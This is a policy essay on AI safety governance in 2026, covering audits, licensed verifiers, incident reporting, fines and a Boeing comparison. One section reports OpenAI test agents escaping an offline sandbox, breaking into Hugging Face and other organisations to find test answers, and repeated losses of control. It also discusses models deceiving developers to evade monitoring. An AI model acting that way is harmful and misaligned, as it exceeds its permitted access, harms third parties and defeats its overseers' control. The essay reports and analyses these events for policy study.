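Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, the IAPP's news editor, notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. No agency can fine a company for skipping a layer or order it to follow the auditor's advice. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which sues companies for deceiving consumers.

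The accord could still have some legal effect through California's SB 53, which bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that falsely said an auditor had approved its controls might break that law, but a company would not break it by openly abandoning the accord.

The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what "independent" means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. Even the Digital Services Act, whose auditors have struggled to judge algorithms, bars firms from auditing a platform if they have recently sold it related services.

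Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What the companies have done since

The accord set no dates. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies to agree on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee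 meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

A company can meet all of these deadlines without anybody having tested a model. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, which is an odd order. An auditor with a strong bargaining position could use that month to argue for better standards. A weaker auditor will wait for the company to write its standards and then check the company against them, as many platform auditors have done in Europe.

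Anthropic has gone further than the accord asks. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

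The accord did little to bring about this arrangement. Amodei had already promised to bring evaluators into the company, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, eleven days before the signing. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to do such work. Anthropic also concedes that nobody has yet settled what these evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

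On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some answers in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full control over what they write, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. The last condition is easy for a small nonprofit to meet but could be hard for a large consulting firm. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has customers who want to use the models it will be testing. The forum also wants each developer to have several evaluators and to let them reveal where they disagree. This would help readers more than a rule on conflicts alone, because they could compare evaluators and more easily spot a lenient one.

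### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

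METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was published in November and covered only the July models, so it doesn't show that the risk from later models is low.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that some is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. A second evaluator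 with the same access would be a better check than a longer public report.

In its review, unlike most auditors under the Digital Services Act, METR judged the danger for itself and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, instead of checking only whether the company had followed its own procedure. But METR can't order Anthropic to change anything, and no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

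### How a licensed verifier would work

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to oversee companies. A government might, for example, set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which. If the cars overseen by one regulator crash too often, the government can take away that regulator's licence.

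American bills call such a body an independent verification organization. Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay also describes the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026 that would apply to the largest frontier developers. Connecticut passed its pilot in spring 2026 as part of a broader AI law, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

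| Scheme | Who approves the private body | What it checks | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifiers need a licence and report to federal overseers | How the developer manages risk | Nothing extra, because hiring a verifier would be compulsory |
| California, SB 813 | The state attorney general, in the version AI Frontiers describes | Whether the developer meets the private body's standards | A shield against some lawsuits, in that version |
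| California, AB 1405 | Auditors join a state registry | Compliance with state law | No stated legal benefit |
| Connecticut pilot | The consumer protection department, for up to five verifiers | Whether the developer qualifies for certification | Help in court, but not complete protection |

AI Frontiers says that SB 813 failed in this year's legislative session, but a press release of 18 November 2026 from the Governor of California lists it as recently signed. The release is probably more reliable, since it comes from the office that signs bills. It describes the law as a framework for verifiers that can assess AI systems for safety and risk, but doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, so that protection may have been removed before the bill became law. AB 1405, which the release also lists as signed, sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. California's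 proposed baseline standards would go further by making independent testing compulsory.

If certification shields a developer from lawsuits, people harmed by a model that a lax verifier approved lose their claim against the developer. A plain duty to obtain certification does not carry this danger. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still examine the quality of the certification. Edelman's work on civil rights law suggests that courts may not look closely, and they could accept a certificate as evidence of compliance, as they have accepted employers' equal opportunity offices.

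In the verifier schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the body that certifies them. AI Frontiers regards this as the main flaw, and the Gujarat experiment supports that view. Competition among verifiers may make the problem worse, because a developer in a hurry would rather buy a quick certificate than a thorough one, though supporters expect verifiers to compete by finding better tests. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would punish a lax verifier once its clients caused too many accidents.

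Officials could use crash rates to compare private regulators of car safety, because cars crash often enough to show a difference. This wouldn't work for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. A strict verifier and a careless one could both go ten years without a disaster, and the first disaster might be the only evidence the government ever received. Officials would have to judge the verifiers by the quality of their tests instead.

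### Could the state do the work itself?

To police licensed verifiers, a government must be able to recognise a bad test of a dangerous model. A government that can do that seems able to police the developers directly. On this argument, licensing only adds a layer of companies between the public and the danger.

Supporters reply that private bodies have more expertise. They can pay closer to what AI companies pay, which governments rarely do, and a government agency could check their work in less time than it would take to do it. If five verifiers each ran 200 tests a year, an agency could repeat 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and do a twentieth of the work. No verifier would know in advance which of its results the agency would repeat. The agency could have a smaller staff, but it would still need people skilled enough to run every kind of test.

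Speed is a better argument for licensed verifiers. When models learn to recognise a test, a verifier can replace it the same week, while an agency may need months to change a formal rule. Speed matters because AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. But a legislature could let an agency's scientists change their tests without a new rule. China's officials already ask models their own questions, separately from the published standard.

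### Insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect its clients, demand safeguards and charge reckless developers more. The state would therefore not have to judge the quality of each inspection.

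The incentive weakens for the worst accidents. An insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Compulsory insurance looks more useful for common and moderate harms, such as a model breaking into another company's network during a test.

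Insurers have helped create a lasting system of private safety checks before. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago with backing from fire insurers, who were worried about new electrical wiring. UL writes safety standards, tests products against them and inspects the factories that make them. Manufacturers pay for the tests, just as AI developers would pay a verifier.

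UL's mark kept its value partly because people other than the manufacturers relied on it. Insurers had to pay for fire damage, and shops and local building inspectors could turn away products without the mark. UL also had thousands of clients, so it did not depend on any one of them. The federal government supports the system too, by requiring many electrical products used at work to be certified by a laboratory it recognises.

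An AI verifier would have few of these advantages. If the six signatories of the accord were its whole market and paid similar fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. AI models are also much harder to test than toasters, because they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Business customers and insurers could provide some of the missing pressure by refusing models without a credible certificate, but they would first need to know which certificates were credible.

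### How private regulators become public ones

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it. It grew out of the dealers' association whose inspectors reached so many more firms than the government's did in the 1960s. Government control over it has increased in stages:

- In 1938 Congress let securities dealers form associations to police themselves, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
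- In 1975 it required the SEC's approval for most changes to an association's rules, and let the SEC amend those rules itself.
- In 1983 it ended the option for most brokers to stay outside the association.
- In 1996 the SEC found that the association had neglected evidence of its own members keeping prices on the Nasdaq market in their favour, and made it reform.
- In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

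In *Becoming a Fifth Branch*, Birdthistle and Henderson (2013) argue that bodies like FINRA have turned from self-regulators into something close to government agencies. This happened partly in response to failures, as in 1996, and partly because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to a private body without an agency to supervise it. A federal law that let verifiers block the release of a model would probably face the same limit, so from the start an agency would need the final say and the expertise to use it.

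FINRA's history therefore supports half of the argument against licensing. The government eventually had to supervise the private regulator closely, but the SEC didn't take over routine inspections because FINRA's staff could visit thousands of firms that the SEC could not. Delegation still saved the government much work after it had taken control of the rules.

The saving would be much smaller for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers. Putting a team the size of METR's at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, as many as the EU's evaluation unit had in July 2026. A developer could also leave a strict verifier for another one, whereas brokers can't leave FINRA for a rival. A government that licenses verifiers could prevent such switching by assigning them to developers itself.

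### Which audits should be public?

Public bodies can audit some parts of a developer's work and private auditors can audit others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine industries to work out who should check what in advanced AI. They found that the right division depends on each industry's conditions. Public auditors make more sense where the potential harm is great, where the audit exposes sensitive information, and where outsiders would find it expensive to verify a company's claims.

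All three conditions hold for frontier AI, but more strongly for some audits than for others. The study recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. It recommends leaving checks of a company's management and security to private auditors under public oversight, because other industries already have firms that know how to do this. Private auditors could also run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

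Public bodies would need far more staff to do their share. The study suggests, by analogy with nuclear safety and the life sciences, that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people. The lessons of those industries are harder to apply to the tests themselves, because nuclear inspectors know much more about what makes a reactor safe than anyone knows about what makes a frontier model safe.

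Under this division, an accounting or security firm could reasonably do much of what the White House accord asks of an external auditor, such as checking whether the internal team reports problems and the company fixes them. METR's work at Anthropic belongs largely on the public side because it involves secret information, severe risks and judgements that outsiders can't easily repeat. For now, METR, a nonprofit, does this work because Anthropic agreed to let it in, and the accord doesn't require the other five companies to give anyone the same access.

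## Incident reports, investigations and penalties

METR could assess the risks from Anthropic's models because Anthropic showed it unpublished data. A regulator also depends on the company for information, since it can't investigate or fine a company for a failure it doesn't know about. Developers train and test models on their own computers, so if a model misbehaves there, the company's staff may be the only people who can find out.

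A company risks an investigation, a lawsuit and bad publicity if it reports a failure, but often risks nothing if it keeps quiet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under voluntary reporting, the most open companies attract the most scrutiny. A legal duty to report makes it risky to keep quiet as well.

### What companies must report

In July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). SB 53 brought such a duty to California in 2026. The Act, reprinted as State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

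- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

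The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too.

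The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

The EU has a lower threshold for reporting. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

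### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

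Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after the event. This exposes a weakness in any reporting duty that starts when the company discovers an incident, because a developer that monitors its models badly discovers less and so has less to report.

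SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Three of the Act's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena therefore concentrate on the fourth, deception. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this or had just used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests of deception probably did not apply. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial damage and was far from causing mass injury.

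*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also concluded the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their laws have the same gap.

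The fourth category has a basic flaw, which is that officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but they receive those details only if the developer has already concluded that one of these is true. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. In an emergency, the developer could send a brief notice and provide the details later. This would produce more reports, but a small office could read a few hundred short notices a year, and it would learn more from many of them than from the report of a disaster already in the news.

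### Who told Brussels?

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Benifei urged the AI Office in response to use its powers more actively. His complaint was a reasonable criticism of a system that made European regulators wait for an American company to tell them what its models had done.

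However, it was probably wrong about what the Commission knew. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of incidents "before they become public". Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Members of Parliament and the public could still have learned about the OpenAI attack from the blog post, because a report to the AI Office is not a public announcement.

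Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report this incident under the AI Act, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. One open question is whether the Act applies to models still in internal testing, and the answer will also affect any investigation the Commission opens.

### Employees who speak up

If a company doesn't notice or report an incident, one of its employees might. SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

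If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is a strong protection, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or an ordinary software engineer who discovers a hidden incident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

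There are also few people an employee may tell. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, during the review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

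The public doesn't know exactly what they shared, so the dismissals may have been justified. But SB 53's retaliation rule would not have protected them for telling an outside evaluator, because evaluators are not on its list of protected recipients. Adding every evaluator to the list could expose trade secrets. A narrower change would protect employees who tell an evaluator already working for the company under a duty of confidentiality. Without that protection, the company can control what its evaluators learn from the employees who know most.

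### California investigates and sues

In September 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month his office served OpenAI with a subpoena. SB 53 contains no power to inspect a developer or demand its records. The office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

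More incidents came to light in the meantime. OpenAI's models had entered government websites in Australia and the United States without permission. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations whose security controls its models had bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information,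 blog posts and redacted messages.

The first page of the complaint cites two general laws but not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people. A traditional example is a factory that pollutes a river. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, the state could also use it to argue that OpenAI broke another statute, such as SB 53. But the complaint's introduction focuses on alleged misleading statements and unsafe testing, which the state can challenge without SB 53.

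OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is a better reason to sue them too than to excuse OpenAI. The court will have to decide which of the state's allegations are true.

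### When older laws do the work

Bonta probably had good reasons to use the older, general laws. SB 53 provides only for fines, while the lawsuit also seeks court orders to change how OpenAI operates, the return of money it improperly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. The general laws can also cover incidents that SB 53 excludes, so the state can argue that an attack endangered the public without showing that it killed somebody or caused $1 billion of damage.

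Four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that AI agents had, among other things, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These groups could not have sued for a fine under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can do that. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that the product was safe.

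General law has drawbacks as a safety regime because it usually applies after the damage is done and gives developers little guidance beforehand. A judge may have to decide how well a company should isolate a model during a hacking test when no statute sets a standard and experts disagree. Courts hearing similar cases may impose different requirements.

Another problem with deception claims is that they punish a company for what it said about its safety, so its lawyers may advise it to say less. SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework create a similar incentive to promise less. A nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger, whatever the company promised.

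The lawsuit may also make other developers less willing to talk to investigators, because OpenAI's admission about its 80 incidents is now evidence against it. A better reporting law could bar the state from using a report to prove a violation if the report was prompt and complete, while leaving the state free to use other evidence. It would also need a heavy penalty for hiding an incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

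If most penalties continue to come from older laws, SB 53 will matter mainly for the documents it makes companies publish. Prosecutors can compare what a company said about its safeguards with what it did. But the legal threat that pushes companies to enforce their own rules will still come largely from laws written long before anybody built a frontier model.

### Maximum fines and actual fines

The maximum fine varies greatly between laws. The table shows the maximum under each law for a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year.

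| Law | Maximum fine | For a $50 billion company | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | No announced fine |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Depends on how the court counts violations | Lawsuit against OpenAI pending |
| EU AI Act, for model developers | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | Requests for information, with formal investigations expected |
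| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | $3 billion | Fines on X and AliExpress |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | About $1.4 million | Frequent fines on platforms, mostly small, under this and related rules |

The penalty in the OpenAI case depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for such a company. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion.

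The Commission's fines under the Digital Services Act have been well below what the percentages allow for the biggest companies. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, two years after opening its investigation, for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertisement database and obstacles to researchers. The Commission was still investigating X's assessment of systemic risks. It later fined AliExpress in a decision that dealt with how the platform assesses and reduces its risks.

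Politics may hold fines down further. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would face serious consequences. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The Commission had not fined any model developer under the AI Act in the first four months.

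Chinese regulators rely more on orders than on large fines. Weibo's 44 fines in 2021 averaged only 325,000 yuan, or about $50,000. Regulators can also suspend a service or close it altogether, as they did with Neihan Duanzi, so even a company that isn't worried by small fines has to take their orders seriously.

### When safety work pays

A simple calculation shows why these differences matter. Suppose that a company can either do real safety work or produce documents that only look like it. Safety work makes financial sense if

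C < p × (F + L) + A

where C is the extra cost of the safety work over paper compliance, p is the chance of being found out, F is the fine, L is any other loss that follows, such as lost customers, and A is the accident losses the company avoids.

If safety work would delay a release at a cost of $10 million, a single fine under SB 53 would not by itself deter a company from doing the paperwork instead of the safety work. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, a company with a 50 per cent chance of being caught faces an expected fine of $0.5 million, so it would expect to save $9.5 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would save $9 million. To deter it at a 50 per cent chance of detection, California would have to raise the maximum above $20 million or prove more than 20 separate violations.

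Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company with a turnover of $50 billion can face a fine of $1.5 billion. Even at a 1 per cent chance of paying it, the expected fine is $15 million, more than the delay would cost. The fine deters the company as long as the chance of paying is above two-thirds of 1 per cent.

That assumes the Commission would impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine the size of X's, about $140 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 7 per cent. With so few people evaluating models, the AI Office might catch 7 per cent of missing assessments but could struggle to catch that share of polished assessments built on weak tests.

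Closure works in the same way. If a Chinese service is worth $2 billion to its owner, a 1 per cent chance of closure is an expected loss of $20 million, far more than any fine under the Cybersecurity Law.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is that paper compliance may be legal. The calculation assumes that a company caught in paper compliance would be fined, but a developer that wrote a vague framework and followed it has not broken SB 53. A larger fine would not change that developer's behaviour, because its chance of paying is close to zero however carefully the state investigates. The dispute over Astra's missing tier may be an example.

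The company also influences its chance of being caught, because a thorough test may reveal a danger that the company then has to report, while a weak test leaves less evidence. Punishing every failure that a company finds may reduce failures, but it may also discourage testing. Fines should therefore be much higher for hiding an incident than for having one. SB 53 sets the same $1 million limit for failing to report an incident as for breaking the framework, although a court can set the amount according to how serious the violation was.

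An AI company may bear only part of the losses from an accident it causes. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack on its own systems, and the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified may have had to check theirs. Unless they sue successfully, OpenAI has no financial reason to take their losses into account. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so it could not pay in full even if a court ordered it to.

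Other losses give companies a stronger reason to do safety work than the fine does. The AI Office can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, which could cost a developer far more than $10 million. Business customers may leave after a security failure, and researchers may resign. OpenAI probably did much of its work after the Hugging Face attack to avoid such losses, since it introduced new controls before any regulator had punished it.

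Competition, however, weakens deterrence. A delay might cost a developer $10 million when it has a comfortable lead, but much more when a rival is about to release a better model, while the fine stays the same. Setting the fine as a percentage of turnover doesn't solve this for a start-up with little revenue and a valuable model. The AI Act's €15 million alternative helps somewhat, but SB 53 wouldn't fine such a start-up at all, because its penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

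Finally, the people who make the decisions have different interests from the company's. A manager may earn a bonus for releasing a model on time and leave before the company pays a fine two years later. SB 53 fines only the developer, whereas China also punishes individuals, as it did Kuaibo's chief executive. Personal penalties get executives' attention but also give them a stronger reason to hide what went wrong, which makes protecting whistleblowers more important.

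## What happened when other industries were left to check themselves

Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the government's behalf are in much the same position as an AI developer's safety staff, because their findings can delay a product their employer wants to sell. Aviation, banking, chemicals and data protection have relied on companies to enforce public rules long enough for researchers and official investigators to judge the results.

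### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety standards before airlines can fly it. The use of private individuals for this work dates back to the 1920s, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress (Elias, 2021). Under its current programme, created in 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company. Selected employees then inspect and test the company's designs and decide for the FAA whether the designs comply. These employees are legally independent of the company in this role, but it still pays and supervises them.

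The FAA wanted to leave routine work to the companies so that its own engineers could concentrate on new and dangerous features. Previously, the FAA appointed the inspectors, who were individual engineers and dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Boeing appoints about 1,500 representatives, who communicate with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. As a result, the FAA had far fewer questions to answer but also heard fewer concerns.

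Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year. Even after the 737 MAX crashes, an expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation found delegation appropriate and effective, and recommended keeping it with some changes. But the safety record can't be credited to delegation alone. Airlines must report serious failures and defects to the FAA, which can order every operator of a model to fix a problem. Many of the aircraft flying in those years also dated from before the 2005 programme.

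### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new flight software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

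*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA delegated more of the plane's certification to Boeing over time. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated that to Boeing too. Its office for overseeing Boeing had between 42 and 45 staff, or about one for every 35 Boeing representatives. Stein and colleagues' description of aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of an audit fits the FAA's formal role better than its work on the MAX.

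In 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with MCAS, one of Boeing's representatives asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "no real requirement violation", and nobody told the FAA about the concern. Three years earlier, Boeing staff had discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". According to the committee's staff, a Boeing representative approved that approach, though Boeing's lawyers dispute their reading of the meeting.

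The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the software that mattered most, until after the first crash. Both organisations had done most of what the procedure required, but it didn't require anyone at the FAA to examine MCAS.

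In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2018 and 2019 the company's certification unit completed seven internal audits, which found no violations of the FAA's rules on undue pressure. According to Elias, the auditors found that Boeing had communicated its process for reporting concerns well, although in one audit they noted that staff had little confidence in it. Meanwhile, the FAA opened formal action against Boeing in November 2018 over five specific cases. The episode closely fits Michael Power's criticism that auditors check the system instead of the activity.

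The penalties before the crashes were too small to matter. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 FAA cases and investigations, and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It had earned more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a newspaper report that Boeing later missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties. Boeing did not agree to pay a criminal penalty until January 2021, when it accepted one of $243.6 million, along with about $2.3 billion in compensation, over charges that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

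The government also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the rate it considered acceptable. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. It decided that new instructions to pilots would keep the risk tolerable until July 2019, but the second plane crashed that March.

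### What Congress changed

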